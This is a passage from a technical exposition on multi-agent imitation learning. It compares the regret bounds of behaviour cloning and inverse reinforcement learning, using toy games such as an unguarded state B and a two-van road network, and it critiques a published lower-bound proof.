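|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | no choice | No payment, and the game remains in A |
| A | go | no choice | No payment, and the game moves to B for good |
| B | take | open | Player 2 pays player 1 one point |
| B | take | guard | No payment |
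| B | wait | open or guard | No payment |

The expert recommends "stay" in A and (wait, guard) in B. If player 1 goes to B anyway, player 2 is guarding and there is nothing to take, so player 1 earns zero, the same as staying. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating either, so the expert's regret is zero.

The learner also recommends "stay" in A, but it recommends (wait, open) in B. Every demonstration consists of H repetitions of "stay" in A. The cloning error is an average over the states the expert visits, so it is zero because the expert visits only A, where the learner matches it. Both occupancy measures put all their weight on "stay" in A, so the average reward per step is f(A, stay) for both expert and learner for any f, and the moment-matching error is also zero.

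Player 1 can now go to B in the first step and take at every later step, which earns H − 1 points. In an episode of 100 steps, player 2 loses 99 points because of a recommendation that would never come up in a test where both players obey. Regret is calculated as if player 1 knows B is unguarded. In practice player 1 might have to find that out, but a single visit would be enough.

In the two-van example, the learner only had to stay out of the dead end. In this game, player 1 alone decides whether to enter B, and player 2 suffers the loss, so teaching the pair to stay out of B does not protect player 2 if player 1 enters it on purpose.

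### A twin game with the same demonstrations

Nothing in the demonstrations favours any other action over "open". In a twin game, "guard" and "open" swap roles, so player 2 loses a point under (take, guard) and nothing under (take, open). The expert in the twin game recommends "stay" in A and (wait, open) in B. Its demonstrations again consist of H repetitions of "stay" in A, so a learner cannot tell the two games apart.

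A learner that copies "stay" still has to recommend something to player 2 in B:

| Recommendation to player 2 in B | Regret in the original game | Regret in the twin game |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | H − 1 | 0 |
| Always guard | 0 | H − 1 |
| Toss a fair coin in each step | (H − 1)/2 | (H − 1)/2 |

The coin has the best worst case of the three, and no other learner can improve on it by the sum of the two players' regrets. To prove this for every learner, including those that sometimes send player 1 to B, let q_h be the probability that the learner tells player 2 to open if the game is in B at step h. Suppose player 1 goes at once and then always takes. Player 1's expected return is

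q_2 + … + q_H in the original game, and (1 − q_2) + … + (1 − q_H) in the twin.

The two returns add up to H − 1, so at least one of them is (H − 1)/2 or more. Take the game in which this happens, and let J_1(σ) be what player 1 earns there when both players obey. Player 1's regret is at least (H − 1)/2 − J_1(σ). Player 2 loses J_1(σ) by obeying and could lose nothing by always choosing the safe action in B, so player 2's regret is at least J_1(σ). When we add the two regrets, J_1(σ) cancels:

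regret of player 1 + regret of player 2 ≥ (H − 1)/2

If the learner copies "stay", J_1(σ) is zero and player 1's regret alone reaches this bound. Otherwise the regret may be split between the two players, but the larger of their regrets is still at least (H − 1)/4. If the algorithm makes random choices during training, the same argument, applied to the average of q_h over those choices, bounds the expected regret.

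The proof holds however the learner was trained and however much data it had. A million demonstrations of "stay" contain no more information about B than one does. The proof holds even if the learner knows that it faces one of these two games and that the expert is an equilibrium, because it can then infer that the expert protects player 2 in B, but not how. Tang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own example, even with unlimited samples along the expert's path.

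Different data would solve the problem. If the expert sometimes visited B, the recordings would eventually show which action is safe. Freihaut and colleagues also consider demonstrations from several equilibria of the same game. In the original game, for example, a second expert could send player 1 to B while player 2 guards. This is also an equilibrium, because player 1 earns zero either way, and recordings of both experts would cover both states. Freihaut and colleagues consider such data rarely realistic, since a developer usually has logs of what one system did.

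### Why a simulator without rewards does not help

Practice in a simulator gave inverse reinforcement learning a decisive advantage in the two-van example, but it makes no difference here because both games have the same transitions: "stay" leads back to A, "go" leads to B, and B leads to B. With a perfect simulator of these transitions, the learner can send player 1 to B and confirm that B is one step away and has no exit, but every simulated run looks the same in both games. The learner therefore ends up with the same policy in both, and the bound of (H − 1)/2 still applies.

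Suppose an early policy sends player 1 to B in some runs. The expert's runs never include B, so the discriminator assigns a reward of −1 to every step there. Training on that reward makes "go" rarer, but the penalty is the same whether player 2 guards or opens, because the demonstrations contain no action in B that would favour either. Once the policy always stays in A, its runs match the demonstrations and no reward function can separate them. Training then stops, and the recommendation for B stays as it was at that point.

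Forcing player 1 into B during practice would not help either, because there would still be no expert behaviour in B to compare with the learner's. If the simulator also showed the true rewards, the learner could see which pair of actions loses player 2 a point and recommend the other action. But the learner was imitating an expert because it did not have those rewards.

### Failure for every non-interactive algorithm

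In the example of Tang and colleagues, by contrast, a learner that knows the transitions can avoid the trap by steering back towards states that the expert visited, as Freihaut and colleagues point out. From s_1, the pair (3, 3) leads back to the lower road, so the learner could recommend (3, 3) there without having seen the expert do it. Agent 1 would then gain nothing from the detour.

The theorem of Tang and colleagues is also limited because it exhibits only one learner that matches the expert perfectly and has large regret. It does not rule out an algorithm that picks a better policy among all those that match.

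Freihaut and colleagues rule this out. They prove that for every non-interactive algorithm there is a two-player zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap of its output is of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the algorithm knows the transitions and has unlimited demonstrations. Their result differs from that of Tang and colleagues, who fix a game and find a bad learner for it, because here the game is chosen after the algorithm. A developer who doesn't know in advance which game the drivers are playing therefore can't choose a non-interactive algorithm that is safe in every possible game.

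Their game again has a state s_1 that the expert never visits. Each joint action in s_1 leads to a different state, so two players with ten actions each have 100 possible destinations. In some of these player 1 can exploit player 2, in others player 2 can exploit player 1, and the rest favour neither. The transition function specifies where each joint action leads, but the rewards determine which destinations are dangerous. There is no longer a recognisable way back to the expert's path. The A/B game needs only two states to produce the same effect, because the payments in B depend directly on the actions.

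The proof averages over a family of games, much as the argument above compares two. The games share their demonstrations and transitions but differ in which actions are safe. The algorithm receives the same input in all of them, so it cannot adapt its output to the game. If n actions are equally plausible candidates for the safe one, a policy picks the safe action with probability 1/n on average over the family. In at least one of the games, it therefore picks a wrong action with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This bound is 50% with two candidates, as in the coin toss from the table, and 90% with ten.

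### Deviations that would not pay against the expert

The theorem of Freihaut and colleagues concerns games in which the concentrability coefficient, which counts only deviators who play a best response to the expert, is infinite. The A/B game is one of these. When player 2 guards, player 1 earns as much by going to B as by staying, so going to B is a best response, and it leads to a state that never appears in the demonstrations. The theorem leaves open whether the problem disappears when going to B earns player 1 less than staying against the expert.

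A small change to the game shows that it does not. Suppose player 1 pays player 2 a fee of 0.1 for each step in B. Player 1 now loses 0.1 per step in B when the expert guards, so no best response to the expert goes there and the coefficient is finite. But if the learner recommends "open", player 1 still makes 0.9 per step. Even if the learner chooses between "guard" and "open" with a fair coin, player 1 makes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per step.

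*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version with a three-state game. One player alone controls entry to a state where correct play by the opponent would punish the visit, so nobody enters it in equilibrium. The learner has never seen correct play there and cannot punish a player who enters. For any non-interactive algorithm, some version of this game leaves a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60, again using the summed form of the gap. The constant is small, but the bound grows linearly with H, as before. The new service should therefore be judged by whether a driver would gain by leaving its route, even if no sensible driver would have left the old service's route.

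### Unseen states that resemble familiar ones

All of these constructions treat the unseen state as unrelated to anything in the demonstrations. In a real road network, a junction missing from the logs may look much like one that appears in them. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study games in which known numerical features describe each state and action. They assume that, as long as the other players follow the expert, a player's expected rewards and transitions are linear in these features. The learner can then use what it observes in one state to choose actions in another with overlapping features. A version of the concentrability coefficient computed from features can be finite even when the original coefficient is infinite.

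The benefit depends on the features. If each state and action has its own feature, nothing learned in visited states carries over to unvisited ones, and the impossibility result applies again. If all states and actions share one constant feature, the new coefficient takes its smallest possible value, 1. But such a feature can describe a game only if the next state always comes from the same distribution. Useful features must generalise across states and actions while still describing the game accurately.

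No choice of features would help in the A/B game, because player 2 makes no decision in A and the demonstrations contain no behaviour of player 2 to generalise from. Suppose the demonstrations also showed player 2 choosing "guard" in another state with the same rewards as B. A learner whose features treated the two states as alike would then recommend "guard" in B and have no regret. It would be relying on the developer's judgement that the states are alike, which the demonstrations alone cannot confirm.

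## Why low moment-matching error implies low cloning error when the reward class is complete

Neither behaviour cloning nor inverse reinforcement learning has anything to copy in states that the expert never visits. In the states it does visit, the two methods are related, even though inverse reinforcement learning compares rewards over whole episodes and doesn't train the learner to predict actions. Tang and colleagues prove that if the critic can use every reward function from states and joint actions to [−1, 1], a learner with a small moment-matching error must also have a small cloning error. They use this result to extend their regret bound for cloning to inverse reinforcement learning.

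### The worst reward compares occupancy measures

Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure. Since returns are sums of rewards weighted by these frequencies, the expert's average reward per step under a reward function f exceeds the learner's by

Σ_(s,a) [ ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_σ(s, a) ] f(s, a)

A critic with the complete class makes this lead as large as possible by setting f to 1 for every pair that the expert produces more often than the learner, and to −1 for every pair that the learner produces more often. Each term then contributes its absolute value, so

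ε_IRL = Σ_(s,a) | ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_σ(s, a) |

This number is twice the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, so it lies between 0 and 2. In the two-van example, where the learner takes a wrong turn with probability p, a reward of −1 per step in the dead end separated the learner from the expert by p. The complete class also contains a function that adds a reward of 1 per step on the main road, which raises the difference to 2p.

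### Separating the actions from the states

To separate what a policy does in a state from how often it goes there, write ρ_σ(s, a) = d_σ(s) σ(a | s) and do the same for the expert. (This requires a policy that follows the same rule at every step, or a state that records the step.) Adding and subtracting d_E(s) σ(a | s) gives

ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_σ(s, a) = d_E(s) [ σ_E(a | s) − σ(a | s) ] + [ d_E(s) − d_σ(s) ] σ(a | s)

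The first term on the right is the policy part and the second is the state part. Now solve for the policy part, take absolute values and sum over all pairs. Since σ(a | s) sums to 1 over joint actions, the result is

Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a | σ_E(a | s) − σ(a | s) | ≤ ε_IRL + Σ_s | d_E(s) − d_σ(s) |

The last sum is at most ε_IRL as well. The frequency of a state is the total frequency of all pairs that contain it, so

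| d_E(s) − d_σ(s) | = | Σ_a [ ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_σ(s, a) ] | ≤ Σ_a | ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_σ(s, a) |

and summing over states gives ε_IRL on the right. The policy part is therefore at most 2 ε_IRL.

Tang and colleagues stop here and report a cloning error of at most 2ε, because their proof writes total variation distance as the full sum of absolute differences. With the usual factor of one half, the left-hand side is 2 ε_BC, and the bound becomes

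ε_BC ≤ ε_IRL

No smaller constant would work in general. Suppose the first choice in a long episode sends the group onto a left or a right road for good, and each road offers two joint actions, a and b. Ignoring the first step, let the frequencies be as follows:

| Road and joint action | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Left, a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, b | 0 | 0.01 |
| Right, a | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Right, b | 0.01 | 0 |

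The moment-matching error is 0.02. On the left road, only the learner plays b, in about 1.96% of its steps. On the right road, only the expert plays b, in 2% of its steps. The expert spends half its time on each road, so the cloning error is about 0.0198. Shrinking the discrepancies further brings the two errors arbitrarily close together.

The argument also covers generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose critic is a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's pairs from the learner's. Bergerault and colleagues recount that GAIL with an unrestricted classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a bonus for randomness. If that divergence is D, Pinsker's inequality bounds the summed difference by √(8D), so the cloning error is also at most √(8D).

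### The converse costs a factor of the horizon

A small cloning error says much less about the moment-matching error. In the side-by-side runs behind the cloning bound, the expert and the learner have parted by step h with probability at most ε_1 + … + ε_h. The summed difference between their distributions at that step is at most twice this probability. Averaging over the episode gives

ε_IRL ≤ (2/H) Σ_h (ε_1 + … + ε_h) ≤ 2H ε_BC

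The two-van example reaches this limit exactly, with a cloning error of p/H and a moment-matching error of 2p. The other extreme is a game in which actions do not influence the next state. The expert and the learner then visit every state equally often, so the state part is zero and ε_IRL = 2 ε_BC for any episode length. The ratio of the two errors therefore depends on how much a wrong action changes which states the group visits afterwards.

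The two-van table already put the two errors on different scales, and these inequalities show how far apart the scales can be in any game. With H = 100, a learner with a moment-matching error of 0.001 has a cloning error of at most 0.001. A learner with a cloning error of 0.001 may have a moment-matching error as high as 0.2. Giving both methods the same ε therefore holds inverse reinforcement learning to a stricter standard, and Swamy and colleagues accordingly describe reward matching as the harder problem with the stronger guarantee. Inserting the converse into the linear bound on the value gap even reproduces the quadratic bound for cloning:

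J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ≤ H ε_IRL ≤ 2H² ε_BC

The second factor of H comes entirely from converting one error into the other.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove the corresponding results for a single agent in discounted problems, with a loss that grows like 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL and like 1/(1 − γ)² for cloning. They add that the linear bound does not make GAIL better overall. A fair comparison must hold fixed something both methods use, such as the number of demonstrations.

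### What smaller reward classes overlook

The first step of the proof needs the complete class, because the critic's best reward adds up every difference between the occupancy measures only when the class is complete. A developer may have to use a smaller class. For example, if the logs contain the positions of cars but not the recommendations, the critic can only use rewards that depend on the state, and the moment-matching error is the summed difference in state frequencies.

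Bergerault and colleagues show how much such a critic can miss, using a game with three states and two players who share their rewards. Each player has actions 1 and 2, and the game starts in a state drawn uniformly at random. The expert recommends (1, 1) everywhere and earns 2/3 per step on average. The learner recommends (1, 2) everywhere and earns −1 in every step, the penalty for mismatched actions. Both policies spend a third of their time in each state, so no state-only reward can separate them. But player 2 can restore the expert's behaviour alone by switching to action 1, which gives

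NashGap(σ) ≥ (2/3)/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) = (5/3)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this gap is about 167, and no policy can have a gap above 200. Unseen states do not cause the gap, because every policy in this game visits all three states. With a complete critic, the error would be 2, the largest possible value, because the expert and the learner never choose the same joint action.

Any critic that scores each agent's action separately and adds up the scores gives the same average score to the traffic light and to a learner that tosses a separate coin for each car, because each car goes half of the time under both. The learner's cloning error on joint actions is still one half.

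In the three-state game, the state-only class does not contain the players' true rewards, so the learner does badly even when both players obey its recommendations. Adding the true rewards to the class is enough to control the value gap but not the regret, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose two players repeat the game H times, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The expert draws both moves uniformly and independently, and the learner always recommends rock to both. Each player earns 0 on average under either policy, so a critic that can only use the two players' true rewards cannot distinguish the two policies. But if one player switches to paper while the other follows the learner's recommendation, the first wins every round. The learner's regret is therefore H, while the expert's is zero. The game has only one state, which the expert visits in every round, so the learner's regret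 is not due to poor state coverage.

The expert plays each of the nine combinations with probability 1/9, so under the complete class this learner's moment-matching error is 8/9 + 8/9 = 16/9, and its cloning error is 8/9. In this game, a smaller class would also be enough to detect the learner if it contained the payoff function for each deviation, such as playing paper whatever the recommendation was. The average of that function under σ is what the deviator earns per round. In a game with several states, a deviation also changes which states come next, so an average over the states that obedient agents visit no longer gives the deviator's return.

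### When equal regret implies equal value

Completeness also lets us infer the converse, that equal regret implies equal value. The meeting game showed that equal regret under the true rewards alone does not make agents equally well off. Tang and colleagues prove the implication for the complete class by testing one state and joint-action pair at a time.

Suppose that the learner's regret is no larger than the expert's under every reward function in the complete class, with complete deviations. Fix one state s* and one joint action a*, and give all agents a reward of −1 for that pair and 0 for everything else. An agent who obeys σ then has a return of −H ρ_σ(s*, a*). A deviator can avoid the penalty altogether by never playing its own part of a* in s*, as long as it has another action there. The best return from deviating is therefore 0, and

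R(σ) = H ρ_σ(s*, a*) and R(σ_E) = H ρ_E(s*, a*)

Since the learner's regret is no larger, ρ_σ(s*, a*) ≤ ρ_E(s*, a*). The same holds for every other pair. Both occupancy measures sum to 1, so the learner's cannot be smaller on one pair without being larger on another, and the two must be equal everywhere. Every agent then has the same return under both policies, whatever the rewards are. In the meeting game, under the reward that penalises only (south, south), the learner has a regret of 1 and the expert has a regret of 0.

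The proof gives a weaker guarantee when the regret gap is small but not zero. If the gap is at most δ for every reward function, the learner's frequency exceeds the expert's by at most δ/H on each pair, but these excesses can add up over many pairs.

Equal occupancy measures guarantee equal regret if the expert visits every state, because the learner's and expert's policies are then identical. Without full coverage, they do not, as the unguarded state B showed. Bergerault and colleagues state that, for independent players, a learner that exactly matches the occupancy measure of a Nash equilibrium with full coverage therefore has a Nash gap of zero. The inequality ε_BC ≤ ε_IRL extends the step from matching occupancy measures to matching policies to cover approximate matches.

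### What a complete critic costs in data

The argument so far assumes that the critic has access to the expert's true occupancy measure. In practice it has only N demonstrations, and a critic that can single out any state-action pair also picks up sampling noise. Suppose the expert is a mediator for five drivers, each with a choice of four roads, and it chooses uniformly among the 1,024 joint actions in a single state. If the developer has 100 independent records, at least 924 joint actions are absent from them, although the expert plays these about 90% of the time. The complete critic would therefore assign an exact copy of the expert an error of at least 1.8 out of 2, and would assign a lower error to a learner that only repeats the recorded joint actions.

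Restricting the critic reduces this problem. For a critic with class F in a discounted single-agent problem, Xu and colleagues bound the value gap by

(‖r‖_F / (1 − γ)) · (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The approximation error comes from the limits of the policy class, and the optimisation error comes from imperfect training. The estimation error falls with the number of samples and rises with the Rademacher complexity of F, which measures how well functions in F can fit random labels of 1 and −1 on the sampled pairs. If all those pairs are distinct, the complete class fits any labels perfectly, and the estimation error exceeds the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures. A class of constant functions fits random labels badly and so has a small estimation error, but its critic cannot distinguish any two policies. The factor ‖r‖_F accounts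 for that weakness by measuring the smallest total weight needed to write the true reward r as a combination of functions from F plus a constant. The bound applies only if such a combination exists.

In 2020 the same researchers tested this trade-off on simulated walking and running tasks by penalising classifiers whose output changed too steeply. A moderate penalty gave better policies than either no penalty or a strong one. The remedy is riskier for a developer who cares about deviations, because the theorem concerns the value gap. In rock-paper-scissors, a class containing only the true rewards would give an excellent bound on the value gap, but a learner could match the expert on those rewards and still have regret H.

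The newest bounds put a number on the price. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a single learner that can practise in an environment with unknown transitions. They scale rewards so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their method comes within ε of the expert with

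v_E log|F| / ε²

demonstrations, where v_E is the variance of the expert's total reward and F is a finite class of rewards. The complete class is infinite, but its most damaging reward takes only the values −1 and 1, so it is enough to count the 2^(|S||A|) ways of assigning those two values to the pairs. With 100 states and 1,024 joint actions, the logarithm of that count is about 71,000. For a list of 1,000 candidate rewards it is about 7, so the complete class raises the bound roughly ten-thousandfold. The true requirement may be lower. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can manage with fewer than about v_E/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, and that limit does not grow with the class.

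A deterministic expert makes the task easier, since only one joint action per state ever occurs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, analyse a complete critic for such an expert when the learner knows the transitions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the summed difference between its own frequencies and the recorded ones at every step. Its loss is at most of order H√(|S|/N), and in some environments it is that large. Cloning with a separate rule for each step has a loss of order |S|H²/N. If the expert follows the same rule at every step, the log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues gives H|S| log|A| / N, because there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies to choose from. For 100 states, 100 steps and the nine joint actions of two vans with three roads each, the bounds are as follows, without constants:

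| Demonstrations | Complete critic | Cloning, separate rule for each step | Cloning, same rule at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00022 |

With a separate rule for each step, the critic has the better bound when demonstrations are scarce, and cloning does when they are plentiful. Cloning can learn what a deterministic expert does in a state from a single visit. The critic also compares how often the expert visits each state, and the error in the recorded frequencies shrinks only at a rate of 1/√N. The last column is not a like-for-like comparison, because the critic's analysis does not exploit a shared rule, and its bound might improve if it did.

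### States missing from the records

When data is scarce, a critic with known transitions can also do something that cloning cannot. Xu, Li and colleagues give an example with two good states and an inescapable bad state. An episode lasts two steps and begins in either good state with equal probability. The expert's action leads to a good state, and the only other action leads to the bad one. Two demonstrations both happen to begin in the first good state. At the second step, one is in the first good state and the other is in the second good state.

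The demonstrations don't include the second good state at step 1, so cloning picks an action there at random. It makes a mistake in a quarter of all episodes, and each mistake adds 2 to the loss, so the average loss is 0.5. The learner with the complete critic chooses correctly. Its action in that state doesn't affect the comparison at step 1, but a wrong action would lead to the bad state at step 2, which no demonstration visits.

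In the 2022 experiments, a larger version had 20 states, 1,000 steps and a single demonstration. The cloned policy lost about 999 of a possible 1,000 points, while the learner with the complete critic lost 0.7. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because it learned a separate rule for each step, and the demonstration showed the right action in only one of the 19 good states at each step. A rule shared across steps could have used all 1,000 recorded steps.

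The critic can fill such gaps only in states that the learner reaches while everyone obeys. Half of all episodes begin in the second good state, so the learner does reach it, and it was missing from the records at step 1 only by chance. In the unguarded game, a learner that copies "stay" never reaches state B. The complete class also carries no information from A to B, because the score of one state-action pair doesn't constrain the score of another. A class that links states through shared features, as in the linear games of Viano and colleagues, is not complete.

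## The regret bound both methods share when the expert visits every state

The unguarded state B was dangerous because the demonstrations never contained it. Tang and colleagues study the easier case where the expert visits every state at least occasionally. If the group can also recover from single mistakes, the regret gap of behaviour cloning is at most of order εuH/β, where β measures how often the expert visits its rarest state and u measures how much damage one mistake does. Inverse reinforcement learning has a bound of the same order, because the cloning error never exceeds the moment-matching error under a complete reward class.

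### Coverage and recoverability

The coverage assumption requires a constant β > 0 such that d_E(s) ≥ β for every state s, where d_E(s) is the share of steps that the expert spends in s. In a simple road model with one state per road, β is 0.01 if the old navigation service spends 1% of its steps on a bridge and more on every other road. Long enough logs will then contain the service's recommendations on the bridge. If the service never uses the bridge, β is zero and the assumption fails, however many years the logs cover. The shares add up to 1, so β cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of states.

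Recoverability limits how much expected return an agent can lose from one wrong joint action. Suppose one agent follows a deviation φ, which may be to obey the expert, while the others obey the expert. The advantage A_φ(s, a) is the change in an agent's expected return if the group plays the joint action a once in state s and then resumes this behaviour. It also depends on the agent and the step. A game is u-recoverable if no advantage is larger than u in absolute value.

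Tang and colleagues give the example of cars that miss an exit. If they can rejoin the route after five steps, and each step of the detour reduces the total reward by 1, then u is about 5 whether the trip takes 50 steps or 500. In the two-van game, a wrong turn at the first junction reduces the total reward by H, so u is at least H. For u to stay small, the detour must also stay short when one driver keeps ignoring directions. If that driver could block the only slip road back, the others could lose reward for the rest of the trip after missing an exit.

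### From the expert's states to the deviator's

With TV(s) for the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's recommendations in state s, the cloning error is

ε_BC = Σ_s d_E(s) TV(s)

An agent who deviates by φ while the others obey the learner visits states with different frequencies, d_σ,φ(s). Coverage limits how much the average can change:

Σ_s d_σ,φ(s) TV(s) = Σ_s [ d_σ,φ(s) / d_E(s) ] d_E(s) TV(s) ≤ ε_BC / β

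The ratio in brackets is at most 1/β because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least β. This step is a change of measure. If φ is obedience, the step bounds the error in the states that the learner visits.

The next step converts these errors into returns. Imagine H + 1 kinds of episode, all with the same deviator. In episode k, the learner issues the recommendations for the first k steps and the expert issues the rest. Episode 0 has the return J_i(σ_E, φ) and episode H has the return J_i(σ, φ), so their difference is the sum of the H differences between neighbouring episodes. Episodes k − 1 and k differ only in who recommends at step k, and the expert takes over afterwards in both. The difference between them is therefore the average advantage of the joint action that results from the learner's recommendation at step k. Summing over k gives the performance difference lemma:

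J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) = Σ_h E[ A_φ(s_h, a_h) ]

where the states and actions come from the learner's policy with the deviator present.

The joint actions that result from the expert's recommendations have an average advantage of zero. Those that result from the learner's can therefore average at most 2u times the total variation distance between the two distributions of actions. Applying the same φ to both sets of recommendations cannot increase that distance, so it is at most TV(s). Together with the change of measure, this gives

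| J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) | ≤ 2uH Σ_s d_σ,φ(s) TV(s) ≤ 2uH ε_BC / β

This bounds the value gap under the deviation and, when φ is obedience, the ordinary value gap. In the three-part decomposition, these were the only two terms that the learner could influence, so

R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ 4uH ε_BC / β

If the expert is deterministic, its own action has an advantage of zero, which halves both terms. The bound holds even if the expert is not an equilibrium. If it is one, R(σ_E) is zero and the right-hand side bounds the learner's regret directly.

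Since regret never exceeds 2H, the bound is informative only if ε_BC is below β/(2u). Even with u = 1, the average error must be less than half the frequency of the rarest state. Bergerault and colleagues point out that if each agent has a separately trained model, the joint error can be as large as the number of agents times the largest individual error. With five models that each have an error of 0.001, the joint error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.005.

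For inverse reinforcement learning with a complete reward class, ε_BC ≤ ε_IRL immediately gives

R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ 4uH ε_IRL / β

Both bounds are linear in H as long as u and β stay fixed. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u grows with H and both become quadratic.

### The unguarded state with occasional visits

The A/B game shows how much regret these bounds allow. The rules are the same, except that each episode now starts in B with probability β and in A otherwise. The expert still recommends "stay" in A and (wait, guard) in B. When both players obey, the game never leaves its starting state, so the expert spends a share β of all steps in B.

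The learner copies the expert in A. In B it recommends "wait" to player 1, but tells player 2 to open with probability ε/β and to guard otherwise. With H = 100, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, player 2 opens in 10% of the steps in B.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning error | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Moment-matching error, complete class | 0.001 too little "guard" plus 0.001 too much "open" | 0.002 |
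| Value gap | No payments while player 1 waits | 0 |
| Regret | 0.99 × 99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 | 9.9 |

Player 1 obtains this regret by going to B at the first opportunity and taking at every step there. Player 1 then spends 99 steps in B if the episode starts in A and 100 if it starts in B, and each step is worth 0.1 points on average. The expert's regret is zero because player 2 always guards, so the regret gap is also 9.9.

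The recoverability constant is 1. No player loses points against the expert, whichever player deviates, so a single wrong joint action can lose or gain at most one point. Because the expert is deterministic, the value gap under the deviation is at most uHε/β = 10. The ordinary value gap is zero. The regret falls just short of 10 because the deviator is in B for only about 99% of the episode.

Calculating this value of u requires knowing the rewards. Tang and colleagues suggest that a developer who does not know them could use the largest u over a class of rewards, as Swamy and colleagues do for a single agent. The complete class would include a reward of 1 in B and −1 in A. With that reward, going to B at the first step would change player 1's return by 198, and uHε/β would rise from 10 to 1,980, almost ten times the largest possible regret.

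### Whether the order of the bound is right

Tang and colleagues give a matching lower bound, using a modified version of their game with a lower and an upper road. The upper road now gives a reward of 1 for only u − 2 steps, where u is assumed to be a whole number, which keeps the loss from a mistake below u. In s_0, the expert recommends (2, 1) with probability 2β and (1, 1) otherwise. In s_1, it recommends (2, 1) or (3, 3), each with probability 1/2. The learner shifts a probability of εH/(2β) from (3, 3) to (1, 1) in s_1 and otherwise copies the expert.

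Both of these joint actions lead to the lower road, so obedient agents earn the same as before. But agent 1 can play 2 in both states whatever the recommendation, and this leads to the upper road whenever agent 2 plays 1 in s_1. The learner's change makes that more likely by εH/(2β), so the regret gap is

εH(u − 2) / (2β)

The cloning error is ε and the moment-matching error is 2ε, so the same learner serves as a lower bound for both methods.

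The published proof misapplies the coverage assumption. State s_1 can occur only at the second step, and the expert reaches it with probability 2β, so its share of all steps is 2β/H. Each state on the upper road has a share of only β/H, so the game's coverage constant b is β/H under the stated definition. The proof includes the factor 1/H in the cloning error but omits it from the coverage check. In terms of b, the regret gap is ε(u − 2)/(2b), which lacks the upper bound's factor of H.

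For example, with H = 100, β = 0.01, u = 12 and ε = 0.00005, the regret gap is 2.5. The expression εuH/β is 6 if 0.01 is used as the coverage constant, but 600 with the correct average of 0.0001.

The example does match the upper bound if the coverage condition applies to each step separately. Under this version, if a deviator could be in a state at a given step, the expert must be in that state at that step with probability at least β. The change of measure then works step by step with the same factor 1/β, and the game has the constant β that the proof needs. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, by Freihaut and colleagues, also compares state frequencies separately at each step. The difference between per-step and average coverage matters for any game whose state records the time, because each state then occurs at only one step and its average share is at most 1/H.

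The A/B game avoids the problem because an obedient pair that starts in B stays there. The expert is in B with probability β at every step, so both definitions give the same constant. For u = 1, the regret is

(ε/β)(H − 1 + β)

which has the order of the upper bound under either definition. The expert in this game is also an exact equilibrium, whereas the one in the example of Tang and colleagues has a large regret of its own (4.9 with the numbers above).

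A variant extends this to larger u. It adds a state C, and "go" leads to B or C with equal probability. Episodes start in B and C with probability β each. Player 1 now loses one point to player 2 per step in B and gains one from player 2 per step in C, whatever they do. The game switches between B and C with probability 1/u per step, except that (take, open) in B leads straight to C. One such mistake gains player 1 almost u points in a long episode. Against the expert, leaving A earns player 1 nothing on average. Against a learner that opens in B with probability ε/β, it earns close to ε(u − 1)/(2β) per step, provided that this amount is small and the episode is much longer than u.

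The order εuH/β is therefore correct for both methods, even with average coverage. The published example establishes it only under the step-by-step definition.

### Which part inverse reinforcement learning improves

The one-step proof for inverse reinforcement learning is slightly wasteful, because it bounds the ordinary value gap through the cloning error. The direct bound from moment matching is H ε_IRL, and inserting it gives

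R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ 2uH ε_IRL / β + H ε_IRL

The second term no longer contains u or 1/β. With H = 100, β = 0.01, u = 1 and an error of 0.001, the general bound falls from 40 to 20.1. Almost all of the 20.1 comes from the value gap under the deviation, which this argument does not change.

How much the improvement helps depends on where the regret comes from. In the two-van game, suppose 1% of episodes start in the dead end, so that the expert visits every state, and the learner mistakenly sends van 1 down the side road at the first junction. Van 1 can undo the mistake by staying on the main road. Its gain from this deviation equals the ordinary value gap, and the value gap under the deviation is zero. In the A/B game, all the regret comes from the value gap under the deviation.

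The table compares these two mistakes with a third, in which the learner always guards B but sometimes sends player 1 there. All three have the same cloning error, and H is 100.

| Mistake | Cloning error | Moment-matching error | Value gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vans: wrong turn in 10% of episodes | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| A/B game: "open" in 10% of steps in B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | 9.9 |
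| A/B game: "go" in 0.1% of steps in A | 0.001 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

If inverse reinforcement learning reduces the moment-matching error to 0.002, the two vans' regret falls from 10 to 0.1. But the error can be that low with the unguarded state unchanged, with a regret of 9.9.

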